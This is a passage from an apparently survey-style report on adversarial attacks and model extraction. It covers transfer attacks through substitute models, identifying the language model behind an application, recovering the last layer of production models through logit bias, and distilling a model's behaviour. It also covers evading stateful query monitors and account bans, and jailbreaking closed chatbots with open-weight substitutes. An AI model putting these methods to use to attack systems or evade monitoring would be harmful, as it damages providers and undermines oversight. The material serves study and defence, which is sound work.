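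A substitute can therefore be a poor classifier and still be useful to an attacker, who needs it to resemble the target only near the borders between classes. In a test on traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes, at 60.12%, produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from the other two, which were 71.42% accurate. The attack is thus less demanding than most model extraction, which aims for a faithful copy. However, the alterations in the digit test were large. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the limit in the CIFAR-10 attacks of Bhagoji and colleagues.

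The same method worked on digit classifiers that the researchers trained through Amazon's and Google's services. After 800 queries, 96.19% of the adversarial examples made with a logistic regression substitute fooled Amazon's model, and 88.94% fooled Google's. Logistic regression gives each pixel a weight for each class and adds up the results. A neural-network substitute did worse, at 87.44% and 84.50%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which probably explains why the simpler substitute suited it. An attacker could have learned the model's type from the documentation without sending a query.

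More queries helped the neural-network substitutes. After 6,400 queries, attacks built on them had a success rate of 96.78% on Amazon's model and 97.17% on Google's. Extending only a random selection of images in each later round, and periodically reversing the direction of the changes, reduced the number of queries to 2,000. This lowered the success rate by only about one point on Amazon's model, but by more than five on Google's.

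### What RAND measured

An attacker who never queries the target has to rely on whatever else they know about it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, measured how much each piece of knowledge helps. The experiment was part of a study of military AI that also covered defences, drone footage and audio.

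The target was a small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, and it classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 73% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to prepare 10,000 adversarial examples at each of five levels of knowledge. When the attacker had less than full knowledge, they trained a substitute model. They gave it a different architecture if the attacker was not supposed to know the target's, and different training data if the attacker was not supposed to have the original data. They then repeated the attack for the lowest level of knowledge after heavily blurring the attacker's data, to imitate an outsider with a different camera or a lower resolution.

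| What the attacker knows | What the attacker must supply | Target's accuracy under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and training data | Nothing further | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | A trained substitute | 10% | 63 |
| Training data only | A trained substitute with a guessed architecture | 16% | 57 |
| Architecture only | A new dataset and a trained substitute | 15% | 58 |
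| Neither | A new dataset and a trained substitute with a guessed architecture | 18% | 55 |
| Neither, with blurred data | The same, using poorer data | 20% | 53 |

Measured by accuracy alone, secrecy helped the defender very little. Keeping everything secret raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by 10 points, from 8% to 18%, or by 12 points if the attacker's data were also poor. Guessing at random among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so a classifier with 18% accuracy has lost most of its value. Zhang and colleagues judge both 8% and 18% low enough to disrupt the defender's operations.

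The second column shows a greater benefit from secrecy. An attacker with the weights can start at once. Without them, the attacker has to train a substitute, and without the training data, the attacker must first find, label and check a dataset. Zhang and colleagues rank these demands as low, medium and high but do not estimate them in money or hours. Collecting data to imitate CIFAR-10 would take very little time or money, because similar photographs are easy to find. For images of a rare military vehicle taken by a particular sensor, it could take more time and money than any other part of the attack.

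### Which secret to protect first

Zhang and colleagues advise defenders to protect the model's weights and training data first. The case for protecting the weights is strong, even though an attacker who already had the training data and architecture gained only 2 points from full knowledge. Stolen weights normally come with the architecture or reveal it, and the attacker can use them without training data. A single theft therefore moves the attacker from the bottom of the table to the top and removes nearly all the preparatory work.

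The accuracy results are too close to show whether the training data or the architecture is more useful to an attacker. The attacker with only the data lowered the target's accuracy by 57 points, and the attacker with only the architecture lowered it by 58. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives each figure a standard error of about 0.4 points. Retraining the models from different random starting values could change the figures further, and Zhang and colleagues give only one result for each level. Their advice to protect the data therefore has to be justified by the cost of replacing it.

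The figures also suggest that each secret is worth more to an attacker who has the other. An attacker who started with neither gained 2 points from the data alone, 3 from the architecture alone, and 8 from both. Hiding the data from an attacker who would otherwise have both therefore reduces the gain by 5 points, and hiding the architecture reduces it by 6. If that pattern holds for other models, a defender could protect whichever is cheaper to keep secret. Zhang and colleagues describe the advantage from leaked implementation details as minor and recommend weighing it against the cost of protection.

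These results all come from one small model, and the attacker's wrong guesses were fairly close. The main text gives the target 64 hidden layers and the mistaken substitute 32, but a note describes the target as a simple three-layer network, so the exact difference is unclear. Either way, the substitute was a smaller network of the same general kind. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that an outsider's substitute turns out much like the target.

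Papernot and colleagues found that architecture mattered more in their own tests on digits. When the substitute had the same architecture as the target, 75.74% of the examples made with it fooled the target. For eight other architectures, the rate was between 43.48% and 65.95%. The rates for those eight levelled off between about 72% and 80% when the researchers allowed larger alterations, so they call the choice of architecture a limited factor. An attacker who must keep the alteration small therefore has more reason to find out the target's architecture.

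Later researchers have tested transfer on similar grids. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) varies the balance of classes as well as the data source and the architecture. A developer may adjust this balance to improve performance, and an outsider may guess it wrongly. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies four of the earlier paper's eight cases to programs that detect faked images. Such tests are worth repeating on each system, and RAND recommends that the US Department of Defense do this for the models it actually uses.

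### How the choice of attack changes the gap

The fast gradient sign method was also a poor choice for measuring how much the weights help an attacker, because it uses them only once. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. They prepared most of the examples on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and tested them on other models. The results below give the share of 1,000 altered ImageNet-style photographs that each model misclassified.

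| Attack prepared on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself (white-box) | VGG-16, another convolutional network | ViT, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| The same method, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS, a recent attack | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

With one step, the attack did slightly better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, the model whose gradients it used. Ten steps raised the white-box rate to 99.6% but lowered the transfer rates to VGG-16 and a vision transformer, because the extra steps exploited details specific to ResNet-50. Hiding the weights then reduced the attack's success rate by 63 percentage points for VGG-16 and 92 for the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and so differs more from the substitute. A one-step test on only ResNet-50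 and VGG-16 would not have shown this benefit.

Newer attacks try to avoid this overfitting. Some use momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, so the gradient at any one step matters less. Others compute the gradient on resized, shifted or partly masked copies of the image, or look for alterations that keep working when the image changes a little. OPS combines gradients over many random transformations, and reduced the advantage of having the weights to 9 points against the vision transformer and 1 point against VGG-16.

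These results suggest that RAND's 10-point gap is possible but not typical. The gap can range from zero to more than 90 points, depending on the attack and how similar the two models are. An attacker with the weights can use a strong white-box attack that an outsider cannot match without equally strong transfer methods, so the experiment probably understated how much RAND's target would lose if its weights leaked. But it may also have understated what a skilled outsider could do, since that attacker can now use OPS.

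Wang and colleagues allowed each brightness value to change by up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, and OPS is much less effective when the changes are smaller. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, set the limit at 4 for ImageNet photographs and used different substitutes. In their tests, OPS raised the average error rate of 68 undefended models from 24% to 68%. This is still a serious attack, but on average the models classified about a third of the images correctly.

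### When the target has been hardened

Transfer is weakest when the target has a defence and the substitute doesn't. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks against 163 target models, using another 18 as substitutes, and sent the targets no queries while preparing the examples. The defended models came from a public collection of hardened classifiers, many of which had undergone adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by an average of 71 points on undefended targets but only 2.5 points on defended ones. With a defended substitute, the average drop for defended targets rose to 9 points, and the best attack lowered their accuracy by 17.

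Matching the substitute to the target therefore helped, though the defended models still withstood most of the attacks. The defended substitute's robustness made little difference, so an attacker doesn't need to find the best one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the same pattern for adversarially trained models, which blocked attacks from standard models but were surprisingly vulnerable to attacks prepared on other adversarially trained models. Researchers who test a defence only with undefended substitutes will overestimate its robustness.

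If attackers do better when they match the defender's choice, then knowing whether a model is defended helps them. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much. Their figures for VNI-FGSM, one attack on ImageNet, are an example. Each cell gives the target's average error rate under attack, including its ordinary mistakes.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
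| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces its choice, it should use a defended model. The attacker will then use a defended substitute, and the error rate will be 36.41%. If the defender keeps its choice secret, it can sometimes deploy an undefended model to make the attacker's guess harder. Let q be the probability of doing so. The best q leaves the attacker with the same expected result from either substitute:

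58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The solution is q = 0.215, which gives an error rate of 36.07%. In this game the secret is worth the difference between the two rates, 0.34 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine attacks on two datasets. In 11 of the 18 cases the defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points by revealing the choice, and in the other seven the defender lost nothing.

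They take this as evidence that transparency can harm security, but the amounts are very small and depend on the defender running an undefended model about a fifth of the time in the ImageNet example, which would make attacks much easier for an attacker who can query it. A more practical benefit comes from attackers' mistakes. If the defender always uses a defended model and the attacker wrongly prepares on an undefended one, the error rate falls from 36.41% to 30.01%, and for the same attack on CIFAR-10, from 29.47% to 15.68%. The secret is worth that much only while the attacker guesses wrong, and an attacker who knows this research would try a defended substitute first.

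### From open-weight to closed language models

An attacker who wants to jailbreak a closed language model can use an open-weight model as the substitute. Somebody else has already paid for the data and training, so the attacker needs only enough computing to run the model and work out the attack. Wang and colleagues include language models among the systems that researchers have attacked through transfer, but image results are a poor guide to how often transfer succeeds against language models. Image classifiers usually learn the same task from similar data, while chatbots that learned from much of the same text may still differ in their safety training, which a jailbreak has to overcome.

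A closed service may also run separate programs that monitor its conversations, as in the better-defended systems that AISI tested. An open-weight substitute doesn't include these programs, so even if the attacker finds wording that works on both the substitute and the closed model, a monitor may still block the conversation.

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives some indirect evidence that knowledge gained on other models carries over to some targets much better than to others. Its publicly documented techniques yielded universal jailbreaks for two of the four closed models but not for the other two. The results cover all the techniques together, so they do not give a transfer rate for attacks prepared on open weights.

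### Spreading the cost of preparation

A substitute can be expensive to prepare and still cheap to use, because the attacker can use it again. If preparation costs F, each use costs c to deliver, and the attacker makes n uses, then

cost per use = F / n + c

In the test on Amazon's service, Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train the substitute and then used it to alter 10,000 images of digits, which works out to 0.08 queries per image, not counting those needed to submit the altered images to the target. The score-based attack on the Clarifai service took about 200 queries per image. At that rate, attacking four images would take as many queries as training the substitute. The two targets and the permitted alterations were very different, and the comparison leaves out data, computing and skilled time, but an attacker with many inputs to alter has a reason to build a substitute.

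Some methods do even more of the work in advance. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that train a generator, a second network that produces the alteration for any image it receives. After training, each new image needs only one pass through the generator instead of a fresh search. One such attack, CDTP, can train its generator on paintings or cartoons and use it on photographs. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, CDTP with undefended substitutes lowered the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 models by 76 points, but lowered that of defended models by only 1 point.

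When an example works on many models, the effort of making it is spread over more targets. Wang and colleagues tested the OPS examples built on ResNet-50 against seven other undefended networks, and each network misclassified more than 90% of them. An attacker targeting several companies that use ordinary image classifiers might therefore prepare one set of examples for all of them. If an attack depends on the details of one target, the gain from that target alone has to justify the effort.

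The number of uses also depends on how long the attack goes unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model against a specific example is easy. An attack that costs $5,000 to prepare costs $5 per use if it works a thousand times, but $500 if the defender stops it after ten. But retraining against one example does not necessarily stop others prepared on the same substitute, so the attacker may keep most of the investment.

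Discovering an attack can also take a long time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a defender could distribute a software fix within hours and develop countermeasures within days or weeks, but they give no fixed time for noticing the attack, which depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. An attack that hides an object is especially hard to notice because the system reports that nothing is there.

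## Learning a model's identity, parameters and behaviour through its interface

An attacker who prepares on a substitute model has to guess what the target is and how it works. Querying the target, if it answers, can replace some of this guesswork. The easiest task is to identify the model, or its type, from a list of candidates. Recovering its parameters is harder. An attacker can also train a copy that behaves like the target without having the same weights. These attacks can take fewer than ten queries or tens of millions, depending on the aim and the target.

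### Identifying an image classifier

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to infer a classifier's attributes from its answers. The researchers first trained 10,000 small networks on MNIST digits, discarded the less accurate ones and combined some of the rest into groups that answer jointly, which gave them 11,282 models. The models differed in 12 attributes, such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the part of the dataset used for training. The researchers showed the same 100 images to 5,000 of the models and trained another network, the metamodel, to predict their attributes from the answers. They then tested the metamodel on 1,000 other models.

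When the models returned a probability for each of the ten digits, the metamodel's predictions were right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for random guessing. Its predictions of which part of the dataset a model had trained on were right 90.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Accuracy improved little beyond about 500 queries.

The type of answer mattered more. A ranking of the digits without probabilities still gave 69.7% accuracy, but the most likely digit alone gave only 39.5%, barely better than guessing. Accurate classifiers nearly always agree on the most likely digit, so it does little to distinguish them. They agree less on the least likely digit, which alone gave 54.4%. Images designed to draw out differences between classifiers raised the accuracy with full scores to 80.1%, but they look unnatural and would be easier for a defender to notice.

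Training the 10,000 networks took 40 days on one graphics processor. The attacker does this work offline and can reuse the metamodel on any number of similar targets. For larger classifiers, Oh and colleagues used 19 public networks already trained on ImageNet photographs. The networks belonged to five architecture families, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The metamodel identified the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000.

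The researchers also measured how much this knowledge helped a later attack. Adversarial examples prepared on several families at once fooled the target 82.2% of the time. Examples prepared on the family that the metamodel predicted fooled it 85.7% of the time, close to the 86.2% achieved when the researchers were told the right family. With the target's weights, the rate was 100%. The gain of 3.5 points from predicting the family is similar to the 3 points gained from knowing the architecture alone in RAND's experiment.

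Identifying a model helps an attacker much more if it reveals the exact network and the weights are public. In *Black Box to White Box*, Kalin, Ciolino and colleagues (2020) tried to tell apart seven ready-made image networks from a popular software library, using all 1,000 class probabilities that each network returned for an image. Their method's average precision, a ranking score that equals 1 when every correct match ranks above every wrong one, was 0.99 for nine of the ten image collections and 0.84 for the smallest, which had only five images. However, they tested only unmodified networks, and the method was much weaker on text, where it could tell two small language models apart only about 60% of the time.

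Both methods depend on having reference models that resemble the target. Oh and colleagues tested targets with attributes missing from the reference models, such as more layers, and their best method kept at least 70% of its advantage over guessing. But *DREAM* (2023), which proposes a replacement, reports that the method usually generalises poorly when the target's training data come from a different domain.

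### Identifying the language model behind an application

Many developers build applications on someone else's language model. They add hidden instructions and perhaps a document search, and often don't say which model they use. Asking the model is an unreliable way to find out. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a wrong name, including one from the Phi-3 family whose answer was GPT-4.

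The method uses questions whose answers differ widely between models but change little when the hidden instructions or the randomness of the output change. The answers need not be true. A model asked for the size of its training set may output a made-up figure, but different models tend to output different ones. A separate network takes all the questions and answers as input and picks the most likely model from a list.

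With eight queries, this network correctly identified which of 42 model versions it was facing more than 95% of the time. Picking one of 42 equally likely versions takes log₂ 42, or about 5.4, bits of information, so each query needs to provide only about 0.7 bits on average. A rival method that Pasquini and colleagues describe needs 300 queries and access to the model's logits, its numerical scores for possible next words.

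The standard version of LLMmap can identify only the models on its list. A second version stores a signature for each model, so users can add new ones. Pasquini and colleagues tested only applications they had set up themselves, and their 42 models are now old, so accuracy may be lower on current products.

If the identified model has open weights, the attacker can download it and prepare a white-box attack. The attacker still doesn't know the hidden instructions or whether the developer has fine-tuned the model, but eight queries have replaced most of the black-box work. If the model is closed, the attacker can prepare the attack through the vendor's interface. The vendor receives the queries used to prepare it, but the company that runs the application sees only the first eight and the finished attack.

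### Recovering parameters by solving equations

Logistic regression is the simplest case of parameter recovery. For two classes, such as spam and not spam, a logistic regression with d inputs has one weight for each input and one constant, β. It returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))

Anyone who sees p can undo the exponential:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

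The attacker chose the inputs x and can calculate the left-hand side, so only the weights and the constant are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to find all d + 1 unknowns, provided no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a model has two inputs. For the input (0, 0) it returns 0.622, so β is ln(0.622 / 0.378) = 0.5. For (1, 0) it returns 0.924, and the same formula gives 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. For (0, 1) it returns 0.378, which gives −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and the three queries have revealed all the model's parameters.

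In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues recovered logistic regressions trained on several datasets this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each copy gave the same class as the original on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, this would have cost less than 10 cents per model. The number of queries depends only on d, not on how many records the model was trained on.

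The researchers also attacked models they had trained through Amazon's service. The attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds on a digit classifier, and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds on a model that predicts income.

The equations are harder to solve when the target is a neural network, because they are no longer linear. The attacker has to search for weights that approximately reproduce the model's answers, much as in ordinary training. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.68% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports that equation-solving attacks usually need one to four queries per parameter and require the attacker to know the architecture already. The attacker may therefore have to identify the model first.

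Without confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to get copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

Recovering the parameters can also save queries in a later attack. An earlier attack reconstructed recognisable faces of people in a face classifier's training data. It needed about 20,600 queries per person, or around 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues first used about 41,000 queries to extract an approximate copy of the classifier, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer. Their approach took an extra ten hours of computing, which the target's operator could not observe.

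### The last layer of production language models

At one query per parameter, recovering a language model with 7 billion parameters would take 7 billion queries, or about 22 years at ten queries a second. The attacker would also need a way to solve the equations. Existing methods for recovering a network's parameters almost exactly work on small, simple networks and rely on changing the input by tiny amounts, which is impossible with words. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore tried to recover only the last layer.

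A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, its earlier layers turn the text so far into a list g of h numbers, where h is called the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g

The width, h, is usually a few thousand, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. Each list of logits therefore has about 100,000 entries but depends on only h numbers. Once an attacker has collected h independent lists, every further list is a linear combination of those, so the number of independent lists stops rising at h and reveals the width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count levelled off at 2,048, the model's true width.

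From the same lists, Carlini and colleagues recovered W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. In principle an attacker could narrow that matrix to a rotation or reflection, because modern language models usually rescale every list g to the same length just before the last layer. The researchers had no efficient method for doing this. An attacker cannot determine which rotation or reflection it is from the model's answers, since the earlier layers could cancel out any of them without changing the logits.

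Commercial services did not return complete lists of logits. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it let users set a logit bias, which raises or lowers the score of chosen tokens. A large enough bias puts any token among the top five. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already shown that logit bias can reveal hidden probabilities even when a service returns only its top choice. Carlini and colleagues, with OpenAI's permission, used logit bias to rebuild full lists of logits.

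| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5 models. Finding the width costs less than finding the whole layer because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens rather than the full vocabulary. It still took up to 40 million queries to find the width of a gpt-3.5 model, but the attack was cheap because services charge by the token and each query contained very few tokens.

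Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. For one version of gpt-3.5-turbo, their count of independent lists stopped rising between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers would raise the count. Nobody has publicly confirmed this figure.

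Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. The width gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which may interest a competitor. Knowing the last layer doesn't let an attacker compute gradients for the input, because these also depend on all the earlier layers. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the set of logit lists a model can produce is almost unique to that model, so a customer could use it to check which model a service is running and whether the provider has changed it without notice.

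### How providers responded, and what came later

After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google of the attack, both companies changed their interfaces in ways that either blocked it or made it more expensive. OpenAI had already closed a related route in 2023, when it stopped users from requesting log probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts.

A service that hides log probabilities but lets users set a logit bias still leaks the same information, but more slowly. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the most efficient attack without log probabilities took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the best attack with them. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency. They estimated that a simple version of the slower attack would cost about $16,000 on a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with about $500 with log probabilities. But one attacker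 could pay once and publish the result, which would let others recover full lists of logits with far fewer queries.

More recent work on recovering weights is mostly theoretical. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that d² + d queries are enough to recover every parameter of a simplified model with a single attention head of width d exactly. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each token influences another. The method again turns each answer into a linear equation. For a width of 4,096, it would take about 16.8 million queries.

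Their attacker can submit any list of numbers as input and receives an exact number in return, whereas commercial services accept only tokens. Real language models also use many attention heads at once. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that different parameters can then give exactly the same answer to every query, so no number of queries can reveal which ones the developer's model uses.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, finds a similar ambiguity in the layers below the last one. In an artificial network whose inputs varied in only a few directions, 87.5% of the weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. The paper is a note by an independent researcher about one very small network, so it is weak evidence about commercial models.

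These ambiguities protect the exact weights but not necessarily the model. Any set of weights that gives the same answers to every input also gives the same gradients for the input, so an attacker who found one could prepare white-box attacks as well as someone with the original weights. The practical barrier is finding such a set. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, and none of the later results goes beyond the last layer of a production model.

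### Copying behaviour without the weights

An attacker who cannot recover the weights can still train another model on the target's answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models, but distilling someone else's without permission is disputed. The copy may have a different architecture and need not share any weights with the original.

Researchers distinguish two aims in copying a model: accuracy and fidelity. A copy has high accuracy if it performs about as well as the target on a particular task, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the target on every input, including those the target gets wrong. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes fidelity as agreement even on adversarial inputs. A competitor who wants a cheap substitute for a product usually needs only accuracy, but someone preparing adversarial examples needs at least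 some fidelity.

Making a usable copy of a model takes far more queries than identifying it because the attacker needs much more information from the answers. LLMmap only has to choose from 42 candidates whose behaviour the attacker has already studied offline. To copy a model's behaviour, the attacker has to observe how it responds to each kind of input that matters. Papernot and colleagues' substitute model still classified digits poorly after thousands of answers, even though the task had only ten classes. A chatbot handles many more tasks, and its answers to legal questions reveal little about how it writes software.

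An attacker can reduce the number of queries by starting from a public model. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) did this to copy OpenAI's and Cohere's paid embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. The copies began as BERT, an older public language model, and were trained on input texts and the lists the paid services returned for them. BERT could already process English, so it only had to learn how the target models represent text. Each long list of numbers also revealed much more than a label would. The copies imitated the originals accurately and at low cost.

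The researchers point out that an attacker could use such a copy to write passages that rank unfairly high in search results, and could expect them to rank high under the original model too. This would be a transfer attack, with the copy as the substitute model.

Attackers also need inputs to send to the model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* reports that in 2021 Truong and colleagues removed the need for a suitable dataset by training a second network to generate informative queries. It treats such work as the technical basis for current distillation campaigns, in which attackers spread their queries over many accounts.

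Even a good copy gives an attacker less than the target's weights would. Its answers are reliable only for the kinds of input the attacker queried, and elsewhere they may differ from the target's without warning. Even where its answers are almost right, its gradients may be wrong. For example, the values of f(x) and f(x) + 0.001 · sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.001, but their slopes can differ by as much as 1. Trained networks rarely differ this extremely, and a copy's gradients are often useful, but an attacker cannot be sure they are without testing the finished attack on the target.

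Someone with the model's weights can compute exact gradients, examine its internal workings and undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. An attacker who has only trained a copy can do these things only to the copy. The copy may also be less capable than the original, particularly if the attacker cannot afford to train a model of the same size, so it may be of little use to an attacker who wants the original's most advanced abilities.

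### Small features that return part of the weights' value

From a chatbot's written refusal, an attacker learns only that the request failed. With token probabilities, the attacker can also see that one wording made the refusal slightly less likely than another, and so which wording to develop further. This in effect turns label-only feedback into score feedback, which explains why access to the logits saved so many queries in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments.

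Fine-tuning services can leak similar information. A customer uploads example prompts with the desired replies, and the provider trains a private version of its model on them. Many services report the loss during training so that the customer can see whether training is working. This loss is the quantity J in the formula for the fast gradient sign method, and for a language model it rises as the probability of the desired reply falls. An attacker can therefore compare the losses for different prompts without seeing the model's probabilities. Without the weights, the attacker can't calculate the slopes of the loss directly and has to estimate them or search by trial and error. The reported loss may also be rounded or averaged over several examples, which makes each comparison less informative.

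Features that look harmless and are useful to ordinary customers can also leak information. Tramèr and colleagues attacked decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it, on a service called BigML. The confidence value often identified the path an input had taken through the tree. BigML also accepted inputs with missing values and returned an output from the point where the tree could go no further. Together, these features helped the researchers reconstruct one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013.

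### Leaks that need no queries

Some leaks bypass the model's interface. A side channel is a physical or technical by-product of a computation, such as its timing or memory use, that reveals something about it. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 attack by Wei and colleagues in which a program running on the same server as a model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. *DREAM* mentions attacks that read a network's structure from unencrypted traffic between a computer's components. Such attacks usually require access to the hardware or the ability to run a program on the same machine, which is easier to get for a model on a phone than for one in a guarded data centre. They often reveal the architecture but not the weights. If a misconfigured server leaves the model file open to download, however, an outsider gets white-box access without querying the model, and the only trace may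 be an entry in the server's download log.

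## Why probing exposes the attacker

Attackers who cannot find leaked weights usually need many queries, and each one gives the defender a chance to notice them. A simple model shows how the risk adds up. Suppose the defender's monitoring flags each attack query with probability p, regardless of what came before. The chance that an attack of Q queries goes entirely unnoticed is then

(1 − p)^Q

If p, the chance that a query is flagged, is 0.001, an attack of 63 queries has a 94% chance of escaping notice. That chance falls to 50% at about 0.69 / p queries, which here is 693, then to 37% at 1,000 and less than 0.01% at 10,000. At this rate, identifying a language model with LLMmap's eight questions would carry almost no risk. The ten-step finite-difference attack of Bhagoji and colleagues takes 61,440 queries per image and would set off about 61 flags each time.

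A flag matters only if the defender acts on it. Suppose the defender closes an account after k flags. Each account then lasts for about k / p queries, so the attack uses up about pQ / k accounts. If a query costs c and a new account costs A, then

cost ≈ cQ + (pQ / k) · A

Suppose queries cost 50 cents per 1,000, each new account costs $5, and the service closes an account at its first flag. With p still at 0.001, an attack of 10,000 queries costs $5 in fees and $50 in accounts. If the service waits for five flags, the accounts cost only $10. A includes the effort of passing any sign-up checks, such as requiring a phone number or a working payment card, so a defender can make probing more expensive without changing the model.

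Flagging more queries is not enough to catch attackers, because some of the flags fall on honest customers. Suppose one query in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and the monitoring flags 10% of attack queries and 0.1% of honest ones. Then only about one flag in 1,000 comes from an attack. Waiting for several flags on the same account makes it much easier to tell attackers from honest customers. An honest customer who sends 100 queries has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of getting at least three flags, while an attacker who sends 100 has a 99.8% chance.

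### Comparing each query with earlier ones

An attacker's queries are related to one another, which these calculations don't account for. A finite-difference attack sends pairs of images that differ in a single value, and a label-only attack sends many slightly different versions of one image. Each query may look harmless alone, but few honest customers send such a series, so a monitor that stores the first image can reasonably flag the second.

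*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) builds a defence on this observation. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones instead of judging it alone. In this design, every user needs an account, and the service keeps a record of each user's recent queries, for a fixed time or up to a fixed number. For each image it stores a short list of numbers instead of the image itself, which takes less space and reduces the risk to users' privacy.

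A separate neural network, the encoder E, produces these lists. The researchers trained it on pairs of images with the loss

‖E(x) − E(x⁺)‖² + max(0, M² − ‖E(y) − E(y⁻)‖²)

The first term shrinks as the lists for two similar-looking images, x and x⁺, get closer. One might be a slightly rotated copy of the other. The second term adds a penalty if the lists for two different-looking images, y and y⁻, are closer than a margin M. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could evade a simpler detector that compares pixels directly, because a small rotation or shift changes many pixels at once.

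When a new query x arrives, the monitor finds the m most similar queries in that user's record and averages their distances from it:

d(x) = (1/m) · Σⱼ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖

If d falls below a threshold, the monitor flags the query. Averaging over several neighbours should keep the monitor from flagging a customer who uploads the same photograph twice, since that adds only one close match. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would raise an alarm if a user sent them in random order. At that rate, a service with a million honest queries a day would get about 1,000 false alarms a day, and they accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

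After an alarm, the service can close the account at once or wait for a random number of further queries. Waiting makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query caused the alarm. Chen and colleagues judge their defence by how many times it catches an attacker before the attack succeeds, because each detection forces the attacker to open another account. Multiplying that number by A gives the account cost in the formula above.

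They also considered an attacker who knows about the monitoring and alters each image before sending it, which they call query blinding. The altered queries look like normal traffic, but the answers still reveal what the attacker wants to know. They report that their defence held up against this. The defence cannot detect an attack prepared entirely on a substitute model, so they propose combining it with a form of adversarial training designed to resist transferred examples.

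Blacklight, a later detector published by Li and colleagues in 2022, stores fingerprints of queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes it as raising an alarm when the fingerprints of two queries match. An ordinary fingerprint function, or hash, turns a file into a short code that changes completely if one pixel changes. Blacklight's similarity hash is designed to give matching codes for nearly identical inputs, so the service can search for near-copies without keeping the inputs.

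### How visible the probing was in an experiment

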